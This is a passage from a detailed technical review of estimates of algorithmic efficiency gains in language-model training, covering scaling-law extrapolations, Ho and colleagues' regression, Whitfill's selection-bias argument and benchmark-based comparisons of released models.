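Hoffmann and colleagues later replaced this rule with a recommendation to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, which they followed for Chinchilla. Other research attributed Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and partly to leaving embedding parameters out of the parameter count.

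Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error instead of running experiments. They took as correct the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted:

L(N, D) = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

For a given budget, they put Kaplan's N and D into this formula to get a loss. They then found the smaller budget at which the best possible split would give the same loss. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets. The table shows the results of their formulas at five budgets.

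| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter, best split | Gain from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 | 560 | 16 | 2.6× |
| 1e18 | 67 | 26 | 1.1× |
| 1e20 | 8 | 40 | 1.2× |
| 1e22 | 1 | 63 | 3.4× |
| 1e24 | 0.1 | 98 | 18× |

The two rules agree at about 6e18 FLOP, where the gain is 1×. Below that budget, Kaplan's rule trains models that are too small on too much text. Above it, the rule trains models that are too large on too little text, and the waste grows with compute. The gain would eventually rise with roughly the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply it by about ten.

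This calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but GPT-3 trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the rule recommends about 0.2 for that compute budget. By the same loss formula, GPT-3 needed about 3 times as much compute as a model with the best split between parameters and tokens, compared with about 11 times for a model that matched the rule. The lower figure is within the 2× to 4× range that Ho and colleagues estimated for the largest models of the time.

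### Rebuilding the total

To estimate the progress made by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute of a typical notable model of that year, a little over 1e22 FLOP. They then multiply three gains:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule
- 3.7× from changing to the best split between parameters and tokens
- 2.6× from everything else, which consists of about 1.3× for the four components in the retro Transformer and an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts designs

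Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year over eleven years. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in log terms, and replacing the LSTM alone accounts for 72%.

The total applies only to that budget. At GPT-3's 2020 training budget of about 3.2e23 FLOP, the same curves would give a gain of roughly 10,000×. At much smaller budgets, most of the gain disappears. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with figures from the 2025 version of the paper, which estimated a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 as models grew. For a developer who stayed at 1e18 FLOP throughout, the gain would have been only 155×. The time it takes for the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve rises from about 7 months to about 13, and almost all of the remaining progress comes from the change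 to Transformers.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

When a gain grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise without any new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage in this example is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, a method that assumes constant gains will report an extra 10× of algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms have not changed since 2018.

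Gundlach and colleagues use their own curves to work through a similar case, a hypothetical series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers all built with one recipe. The models' compute grows by about 4.2× a year, as it has for notable models in practice. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year. They are always 2× more efficient than dense Transformers, in which the whole network processes every token, so the rate of improvement relative to them is 0%. The rate relative to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule changes from year to year.

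All three rates are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A historian asking how far the field has come since LSTMs would use the first. That rate doesn't measure savings for a developer who already has a good Transformer, because the developer would not have trained an LSTM with 1e24 FLOP anyway. A fast rate measured against an old reference is therefore weak evidence that new research will keep reducing the compute needed for training, and anyone forecasting from such a rate should state how much compute growth they assume.

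The 0% figure depends on a mixture-of-experts design giving the same 2× gain at every compute budget, and newer research suggests otherwise. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compared mixture-of-experts and dense models across more than 300 training runs and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows as a power of compute. The advantage is also larger when a smaller share of the network processes each token. The researchers used their fitted formula to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, which needed less than a seventh of the compute of its dense equivalent, as the formula had predicted.

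Forethought places that 7× gain at about 1e22 FLOP and cites another study's estimate of 20× at only 1e20. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360× to almost 12,000×. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better ways of scaling these designs came after the period they study. But some of the older comparisons behind their 2× probably understate the gain too. A reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT FutureTech team's summary of its own paper, pointed out that dense and mixture-of-experts models need very different numbers of tokens per active parameter. A comparison that doesn't use the best number for each will miss part of the difference.

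### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments used around 1e17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the compute budget at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their total. Epoch AI's essay, whose author also led the study that produced the 22,000× estimate, describes scale-dependent gains as plausible but calls this extrapolation heroic. The difference between the slopes might change with more compute, and nobody has trained LSTMs large enough to check.

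The total is very sensitive to the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range is too wide to show whether the 22,000× estimate is too high or about right. Letting the losses at 1e16 FLOP shift as well widens the range to between 17× and 2.16 million×, but those curves no longer fit the experiments. Changing the assumed floor from 1.6 to 2.2 affected the total much less. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress.

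The modern and retro Transformers are another example. Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern one's advantage as a constant 1.33× because the two scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, are nearly the same. Extending the modern Transformer's scaling curve to 2023 compute budgets instead would roughly double the total estimated gain.

The statistical fits are excellent, with 95% intervals of at most 0.001 on each exponent, but they leave out the likelier sources of error, such as tuning. The Transformer's exponent agrees with other published work on similar data, which put it between 0.092 and 0.106. The LSTM's exponent has no such check because there's almost no research on how LSTMs scale, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap. Earlier research was mixed. A study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs,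 while a study that included hybrids of the two found little difference.

Token embeddings also take up a larger share of the parameters in small networks than in large ones. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a width of 32, the embedding table has 1.6 million parameters, nearly all of the smallest Transformer. In the largest Transformer, it still has about 13 million of the 29 million parameters. Because the LSTMs and Transformers both have this table, it hides part of the difference between them in small models. As the models grow and the table's share shrinks, the difference would become easier to see even if the gap in efficiency between LSTM and Transformer layers were constant. The use of 128-token passages may bias the result in the opposite direction, since attention would have more earlier text to use in longer passages.

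Critics have also listed dozens of methods in recent open models that the experiments didn't include, such as Muon and the compressed form of attention in DeepSeek-V3. The researchers reply that they were trying to explain an estimate that stops in 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that their paper explained nearly all of Ho and colleagues' 22,000× gain even though it left out the methods that made long texts practical, which should explain part of that gain. The latest version of the researchers' paper has a lower total, which leaves more of the gain for omitted methods to explain.

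Data could account for some of that gap, but these experiments can't show how much, because they trained every model on C4 and measured loss on C4. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the results of *DataComp-LM* that most common web corpora are within 3× of one another in efficiency at budgets of 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP, although the best filtered corpus reportedly gained 10×. They also leave tokenizers out of the total, though one study they cite found that a poor tokenizer can increase the compute needed for training by 68%.

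Gains that depend on more compute can't explain improvements made without it. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the likelier reason. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM increases as models grow, but Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of heavily filtered data seems to shrink.

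### Sorting advances by their dependence on compute

Before the MIT study, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* dividing advances into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains at low and high compute budgets, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even reduce performance at low budgets but give much larger gains at high ones.

They first estimated gains from published papers. For the Transformer, they used machine-translation results in which it matched the best earlier systems with between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the compute. They estimated a gain of 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, and classed both the Transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent. The 11× figure is unreliable because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 (2.8 million) and Llama 3.1 405B (30.8 million), two models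 that differ in their data, their chips and much else.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps. They added one method at a time to a plain baseline and recorded how soon each model matched the baseline's final loss.

| Method | Estimate from papers | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when running a model) | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
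| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues interpret the first two rows as signs of compute dependence because both methods harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. This evidence is weak because the two sizes differ by only about a factor of two and neither method produced a gain at either size. The gain figures also conflict with the recorded losses. At 110 million parameters, both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline, sparse attention by a wide margin (3.42 against 3.54). Under the study's definition, a method that finishes with a lower loss than the baseline must have a gain of at least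 1×.

The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods changed just as noticeably, falling by almost half between the two model sizes. If that decline is real, these methods also depend on compute and help less as models grow. The gain from rotary encoding also varies between studies. It is 1.35× here, 1.44× in the MIT experiments, and 1.87× in the smaller of these two models.

Multiplying the separate gains of the last three methods gives 3.65× at the smaller size and 1.92× at the larger, only slightly more than the combined gains that Sanderson and colleagues measured. The MIT team found a much larger overlap, perhaps because they removed components from a finished recipe, whereas Sanderson and colleagues added them to a plain one. If modern components rely on one another, removing them one by one will exaggerate their separate value, while adding them to a plain model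 may not. This explanation is a guess, because the two teams also tested different sets of components.

Josephson, a coauthor of the study, draws a stronger conclusion in the post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, arguing that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. One reader replied that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments that used about 1e19 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. The reader also objected that multi-query attention was a poor test case because it is meant to make models more efficient to run, not to lower their loss.

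The reader's main argument was that a gain can vary with compute and still be predictable from small runs. The MIT results favor that view for the Transformer. Its lead over the LSTM was already clear at 1e15 FLOP and had more than tripled by 3e16 FLOP, which a single modern chip can perform in minutes.

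## Regressions on published models' loss

The 22,000× gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for with new training runs comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a single formula to other researchers' published results and trained no models themselves. A regression of this kind can cover a decade of research and include models far too expensive for academics to retrain. Its weakness is that nobody chose the recipes and compute budgets to make a fair comparison.

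Ho and colleagues started with more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations they ran themselves. For 231 of these models, they had all the inputs to the formula, which are publication date, number of parameters, training set size, and perplexity on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103. (The two WikiText collections consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text.) The models date from 2012 to 2023. Their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude, though about 80% of the known values lie between 4e17 and 1e22 FLOP. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, so that a few papers that report many models don't dominate.

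### From a scaling law to a halving time

The formula starts from the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their own models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the size of the training set in tokens. E is the lower limit on the loss, A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues assume that a better recipe has the same effect as extra parameters and extra data, and that both effects grow exponentially with time. They replace N and D with effective values:

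L = E + A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. The regression doesn't estimate a and b directly. It estimates α_year = a × α and β_year = b × β, which measure how quickly each term shrinks over time when N and D stay the same. Dividing by the exponents then gives a and b. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and

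halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (a + b)

In Ho and colleagues' preprint, the central estimates α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004 give an a of about 0.06, and β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036 give a b of 0.90. Adding a and b gives 0.96, which corresponds to a halving time of 8.7 months, or an efficiency gain of 2.6× a year.

Dividing by such small exponents makes the halving time sensitive to small errors in them. It would be 10.7 months if β were 0.05 instead of 0.04, and 6.6 months if β were 0.03.

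The regression also doesn't establish whether newer recipes use parameters or data more efficiently. In the preprint, neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero. When one estimate rises, the other falls, so their combined effect is easier to measure than either one alone. The central estimates attribute nearly all the progress to data, but Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameters.

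### Choosing among 90 versions of the formula

Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the formula, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. Some versions give each benchmark its own constants, exponents or rate of progress. Others allow progress only in the use of parameters, only in the use of data, or only through changes in the exponents.

To compare the formulas, the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the dataset, fitted each formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss and recorded the squared error. They repeated this for every model and averaged each formula's errors. A formula that fits the noise in the data does badly on this test because the noise doesn't help predict the missing model's loss.

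The version Ho and colleagues preferred has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It has no floor because the data couldn't determine its value. In the published paper, this version's average squared error is about 0.047, compared with 0.063 for the same formula without any progress over time, so publication date helps to predict loss. The test is much less informative about what form the progress takes, since most versions with a time trend have errors between 0.042 and 0.050. Ho and colleagues passed over the version with the lowest error partly because it estimates a separate rate for each benchmark and they wanted a single rate.

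An average squared error of 0.047 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in loss. By their estimate, a year of progress reduces perplexity by around 10%, or loss by about 0.1. The typical error for one model is therefore as large as two years of progress, and the regression needs many models over many years to detect a trend. It can't reliably measure progress over short periods or the effect of a single innovation. When Ho and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that weren't Transformers, the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. (A negative value means that efficiency got worse.)

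Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a term that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The fitted reduction was 5.4%, equivalent to a compute gain of 8.4× at 1e22 FLOP and 9.6× at 1e25. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated scaling curves and estimated a gain of 352× from replacing the LSTM at close to 1e22 FLOP. The estimates differ so much largely because Ho and colleagues' term can't represent a steeper scaling curve for Transformers, so the gain hardly grows with compute. The published data slightly favor different slopes, since a version of the regression that gives Transformers their own exponents has an error of about 0.044, a little lower than the preferred version's.

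### Eight months, with two different intervals

Both versions of the paper by Ho and colleagues give a main estimate of about 8 months for the halving time, or 2.8× a year. The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months (1.8–5.3× a year), while the NeurIPS abstract gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months (1.5–64× a year).

Most of this widening comes from a change in what the abstract reports. The preprint's interval covers only the preferred formula, whereas the later one combines the results of many formulas and so includes uncertainty about which is right. The published paper lists 95% intervals for both kinds of estimate, before and after the revision:

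| Estimate | Median halving time | 95% interval | Annual factor at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 | 2.7× |
| Preprint, several formulas | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 | 2.9× |
| NeurIPS, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 2.4–14.8 | 3.9× |
| NeurIPS, several formulas | 7.5 months | 0.9–24.6 | 3.0× |

The remaining differences have two causes. Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred formula's halving time by more than two months. They also changed how they combined formulas. The preprint pooled the ten best results in cross-validation, several of which could come from the same formula with different penalties, while the later version takes one result from each formula. They are skeptical of the very short halving times at the lower end. The later version also reduced their estimate of the gain from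 a better split between parameters and tokens, from 2–4× to 1.25–1.6×.

Several checks gave results close to the preferred formula's 6.1 months. Adding a term for vocabulary size gave 5.5 months, and estimating a floor gave 5.4. Including all the models from each paper, while allowing for their similarity, gave 4.5.

The definition of training data mattered more. The main analysis counts the size of the training set, regardless of how many times a model is trained on it. Some papers in the dataset report 100 to 1,000 passes over the same text. When Ho and colleagues counted every token a model had processed, the median fell to 3.0 months. Assuming a single pass wherever a paper didn't report the number lowered it further, to 1.7 months, with an interval so wide that the progress was no longer significant. Counting every repetition in full is unrealistic, since a model learns less from the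 same text each time, but the result shows how much the estimate can depend on how data is counted, even though that choice is unrelated to training recipes.

Ho and colleagues found slower progress with a simpler method. They selected models with similar perplexity and fitted a line to the fall in their training compute over time. Compute halved every 11.7 months for models with perplexity close to Megatron-LM's and every 16.6 months for models close to ALiBi's, equivalent to efficiency gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Few models qualify for these comparisons, and the preprint's halving times ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 months depending on the reference model.

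### How eight months becomes 22,000×

Ho and colleagues obtained the 22,000× figure by extending the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. They started in 2014 because that is the date of the earliest model in their data with known training compute. A halving time of exactly 8 months would give 13.5 halvings, or about 11,600×. The unrounded 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings:

2^(108 / 7.5) = 2^14.4 ≈ 22,000

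The half-month difference nearly doubles the total. With the 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, the same calculation gives a range from 28× to more than 1e19×, and the upper figure is impossible. Gundlach and colleagues give 22,000× as the gain for the longer period from 2012 to 2023, over which a 7.5-month halving time would compound to about 200,000×. Their experiments may therefore explain less of the regression's trend than the comparison with 22,000× suggests.

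Nobody has observed a gain of this size. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000× saving, and they warn against using the trend to predict how well a very small model could perform with modern methods.

Over the same period, the compute used for training grew even faster. Using an estimate that it doubled about every six months, Ho and colleagues put the total growth at around a million-fold. Multiplying this by the algorithmic gain gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, of which physical compute accounts for about 58% on a logarithmic scale.

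Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in predicted perplexity between pairs of well-known models. Because the result depends on the order in which the factors are added, they used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes 60% to 95% of the gains to greater compute and more training data, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. In the published version, greater efficiency explains 32% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 Transformer, but only 7% of the improvement from that Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they think the share fell mainly because spending on compute rose sharply around 2018.

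### Differences in how researchers tested the models

All the results come from the same three benchmarks, but researchers didn't always run them the same way. Changing an LSTM's vocabulary from whole words to pieces of words can lower its perplexity by about 30%, which would look like more than three years of progress at a rate of 10% a year. Undoing the unusual spacing and punctuation in WikiText-103 improved one model's perplexity by about 10%, or one year's worth. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer passages reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

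They argue that such changes can't explain the whole trend, because testing methods would have had to become 10% more favorable every year. The argument is reasonable for one-off changes such as the new vocabularies, which would add a few years of apparent progress without producing a steady decline. It is less convincing for passage length, which grew over much of the period, although some readers would count the ability to use longer passages as real progress.

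Training data are another source of inconsistency. About 85% of the models had trained on the benchmark's own training text, and most of the others had also trained on its test text. Fitting only the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, so training on the test text probably isn't responsible for the fast rate. Training on similar text can still matter a great deal. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data of one 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. The regression counts such an improvement as progress in efficiency, even if the model has mainly become better at predicting Wikipedia.

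### Compute and publication date rise together

The regression has to divide the yearly fall in loss between greater scale and better recipes, which is difficult because scale and recipe quality both increased throughout the period. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year.

A regression can separate the effect of compute from the effect of better recipes because models published in the same year vary in compute. If models with ten times the compute have a loss 0.1 lower than other models from the same year, the regression estimates that a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.1. It then attributes to better recipes any fall in loss between years that the growth in compute doesn't explain. If all models from the same year had the same compute budget, and that budget grew fourfold between years, attributing the whole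 fall to compute would fit the data as well as attributing it all to better recipes.

This reasoning works only if the large and small models of a given year were trained with equally efficient recipes. Ho and colleagues assume this by using a formula in which a recipe's efficiency depends only on its publication date. Under this formula, a university and a leading company publishing on the same day would have equally efficient recipes.

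### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that laboratories choose how far to scale a model after learning how good their recipe is, for instance from small experiments. Recipe quality and scale may therefore be correlated among models from the same year, in which case the regression will attribute the effect of one to the other.

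In this invented example, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 0.1. In the first period, one laboratory trains with 1e20 FLOP and another with 1e21. By the second period, both budgets have grown tenfold and both recipes have become ten times as efficient, so the true gain is 10×. The table compares three cases. In the last two, one laboratory's recipe is about 3.2 times as efficient as the other's in both periods.

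| Who has the better recipe | First period, 1e20 | First period, 1e21 | Second period, 1e21 | Second period, 1e22 | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.000 | 2.900 | 2.800 | 2.700 | 10× |
| The laboratory with more compute | 3.025 | 2.875 | 2.825 | 2.675 | 2.2× |
| The laboratory with less compute | 2.975 | 2.925 | 2.775 | 2.725 | 1,000× |

The average loss falls by 0.2 between the periods in every row. When the laboratory with more compute also has the better recipe, the gap in loss between the laboratories is 0.15 within each period, so the regression overestimates the effect of compute. It attributes 0.15 of the fall to the tenfold growth in budgets and the remaining 0.05 to better recipes. If tenfold more compute lowers loss by 0.15, a fall of 0.05 is equivalent to 10^(1/3), or 2.2×, as much compute.

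When the laboratory with less compute has the better recipe, the gap shrinks to 0.05. The regression then attributes only 0.05 of the fall in loss to compute and 0.15 to recipes. At 0.05 per tenfold increase in compute, the recipes' share equals three tenfold gains, or 1,000×. The overestimate is much larger than the underestimate because the regression attributes more of the fall to recipes and divides that amount by a smaller estimate of the fall per tenfold increase in compute.

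Whitfill derives the general result for the size of the training set, using a simplified formula with no floor and an unlimited number of parameters:

error in the estimated rate = −(r + g) × c / (v + c)

All the rates are logarithmic. Here r is the true rate of progress, g is the growth rate of training sets, and v is the variance of the logarithm of training-set size after removing its trend over time. The covariance c is positive if laboratories with more data than usual for their year also have better recipes, and negative if they have worse ones. The result holds as long as v + c is positive. In the example above, where compute replaces training-set size and logarithms are to base 10, r and g are both 1, v is 0.25, and c is 0.125 or −0.125. The errors are then −0.67 and +2, so the regression gives 0.33 or 3 instead of the true value of 1. The table's estimates come from these two values.

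The sign of c is hard to know. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive and the published rate too slow. But a company with a better training recipe may need less data to beat its rivals, so if it cares only about having the leading model, it can stop scaling sooner. That would make c negative and the published rate too fast.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the training-set sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill assumed a data exponent β of 0.37 and true progress of 45% a year in logarithmic terms, about half of Ho and colleagues' estimate. Each model's recipe differed randomly from the average for its date, with a standard deviation equal to half the average progress since the reference year. Whitfill varied the correlation between these differences and training-set size from −1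 to 1, running 1,000 simulations at each value.

| Correlation | Estimated rate | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.2× | 50 months |
| 0 (the true rate) | 45% | 1.6× | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5× | 9 months |

A moderate negative correlation could therefore make a true halving time of 18 months look much like the 8 months that Ho and colleagues reported. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumption about how much recipes differ within a year.

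Whitfill also offers tentative evidence that the error is in this direction. β is estimated at about 0.37 in experiments that hold the recipe fixed, which have no selection bias, and at about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Because the rate of progress in data efficiency is β_year / β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would divide the estimated rate by about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

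The factor of nine is probably too large, because the calculation corrects β but leaves β_year unchanged. In Whitfill's simplified formula, as in the example, selection bias changes how the regression divides the yearly fall in loss between dataset growth and better recipes, but not the size of the fall. A higher β therefore attributes more of the fall to dataset growth and less to better recipes. With β at 0.37, dataset growth of about 12% a year would account for the entire fall, and any faster growth would mean that recipes had become worse. Leading models' training sets grew much faster than that, so selection bias alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

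The missing floor is another likely cause. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss above the floor, which falls faster in percentage terms than the whole loss. Ho and colleagues found similar exponents when they allowed for a floor, but their fitted floor was close to zero, so this result is little evidence about the effect of a realistic one. Subtracting a realistic floor would raise β and β_year together and might barely change the rate of progress.

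Even without the factor of nine, the argument undermines the narrower published intervals, which reflect random variation in the data but not this bias. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho concedes that the assumption of equally good laboratories is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's point potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". (Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it barely changed the numbers.) Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold each year, partly because different methods indicate rapid progress.

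The methods share a weakness, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Whitfill's criticism applies to almost any estimate based on models that laboratories chose to build. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a combined benchmark index, reduces the problem by measuring the value of compute only among models with the same recipe. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign recipes or compute budgets at random. Another option is to find something that changed laboratories' compute budgets without affecting the quality of their recipes. Ho and Whitfill argued for experiments in a November 2025 essay, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

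## Benchmark comparisons of released models

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles poorly predicts how well a model reasons or writes code, and few companies publish losses that outsiders can compare. Most recent estimates of efficiency gains therefore start from the benchmark scores of released models. In the simplest version, a researcher compares the scores of an old model and a new one trained with about the same compute.

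Epoch AI's essay on software progress includes one such pair: OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converted this lead into compute using the rate at which MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among GPT models without reasoning training. It estimated a gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between 40× and 4,000× over the five years.

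The compute match between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 is approximate, because OpenAI describes the newer model's training data only as "trillions of tokens". According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller one took almost ten times less. A tenth of the larger model's time is 210,000 hours, which at 40% of the chip's peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second gives about 3e23 FLOP, close to GPT-3's 3.2e23.

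The two models differ in almost every other way. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters to process each token, while gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. GPT-3's training compute would therefore be enough to train gpt-oss-20b on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. OpenAI also chose data for gpt-oss-20b with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and gave it a larger vocabulary.

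After pretraining, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b to reason at length before answering, which GPT-3 was not trained to do. The newer model scores 80.4 on MMLU at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.3 at its highest, so about five points depend on how long it reasons. Even the score at the lowest setting benefits from the extra training, so comparing the two models can't show how much of the gain over GPT-3 came from pretraining.

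Pairs of models that can be usefully compared are also scarce. Epoch AI points out that before GPT-5 came out, models were already scoring close to 100% on most of the tests where GPT-3 got a meaningful score. So comparing models over many years requires some way of linking easy tests to hard ones.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and tests on a common scale. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, keeping only models with scores on at least four. They then fitted

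score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

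The units of the capability scale are arbitrary, so they are fixed by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

A second formula relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. To measure k with less selection bias, the researchers compared only models that shared a recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, an average of 0.168. At that value, moving from GPT-4's capability to GPT-4.5's with a fixed recipe would take about 18 times the compute.

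With k settled, the researchers calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year, so

annual gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6×

The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on k. With the yearly improvement, b, fixed at 0.297, LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives 4.4× a year and LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 12×. The real spread is wider because b also depends on k. A lower k means that compute adds less to capability, so better recipes must account for more of the improvement. Recalculating b with each family's own k gives about 4× a year for LLaMA 2 and 20× for LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, the range across the families is 1× to 50×. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

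They also tried other ways of analyzing the same data. In the table, "best recipes" are the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable.

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from LLaMA families, best recipes | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models, best recipes | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
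| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Least compute used at similar capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

Fitting a single line to all the models overstates k, and so understates the gain, because newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better recipes. For the same reason, the regression can't reliably separate the effect of compute from the effect of recipes. The narrow intervals on some of these estimates are therefore misleading. The estimated gain ranges from about 3× to 20× depending on the method, which is well outside several of those intervals.

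All six estimates also assume that the gain is the same at every compute budget. The researchers had too few models to test whether it grows with scale.

### Catch-up progress since 2023

The last method in the table doesn't need a formula linking capability to compute. Aaron Scher used it for a larger analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

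Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement fell.

| Score | First model on the line | Models on the line | Annual fall in compute |
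|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |

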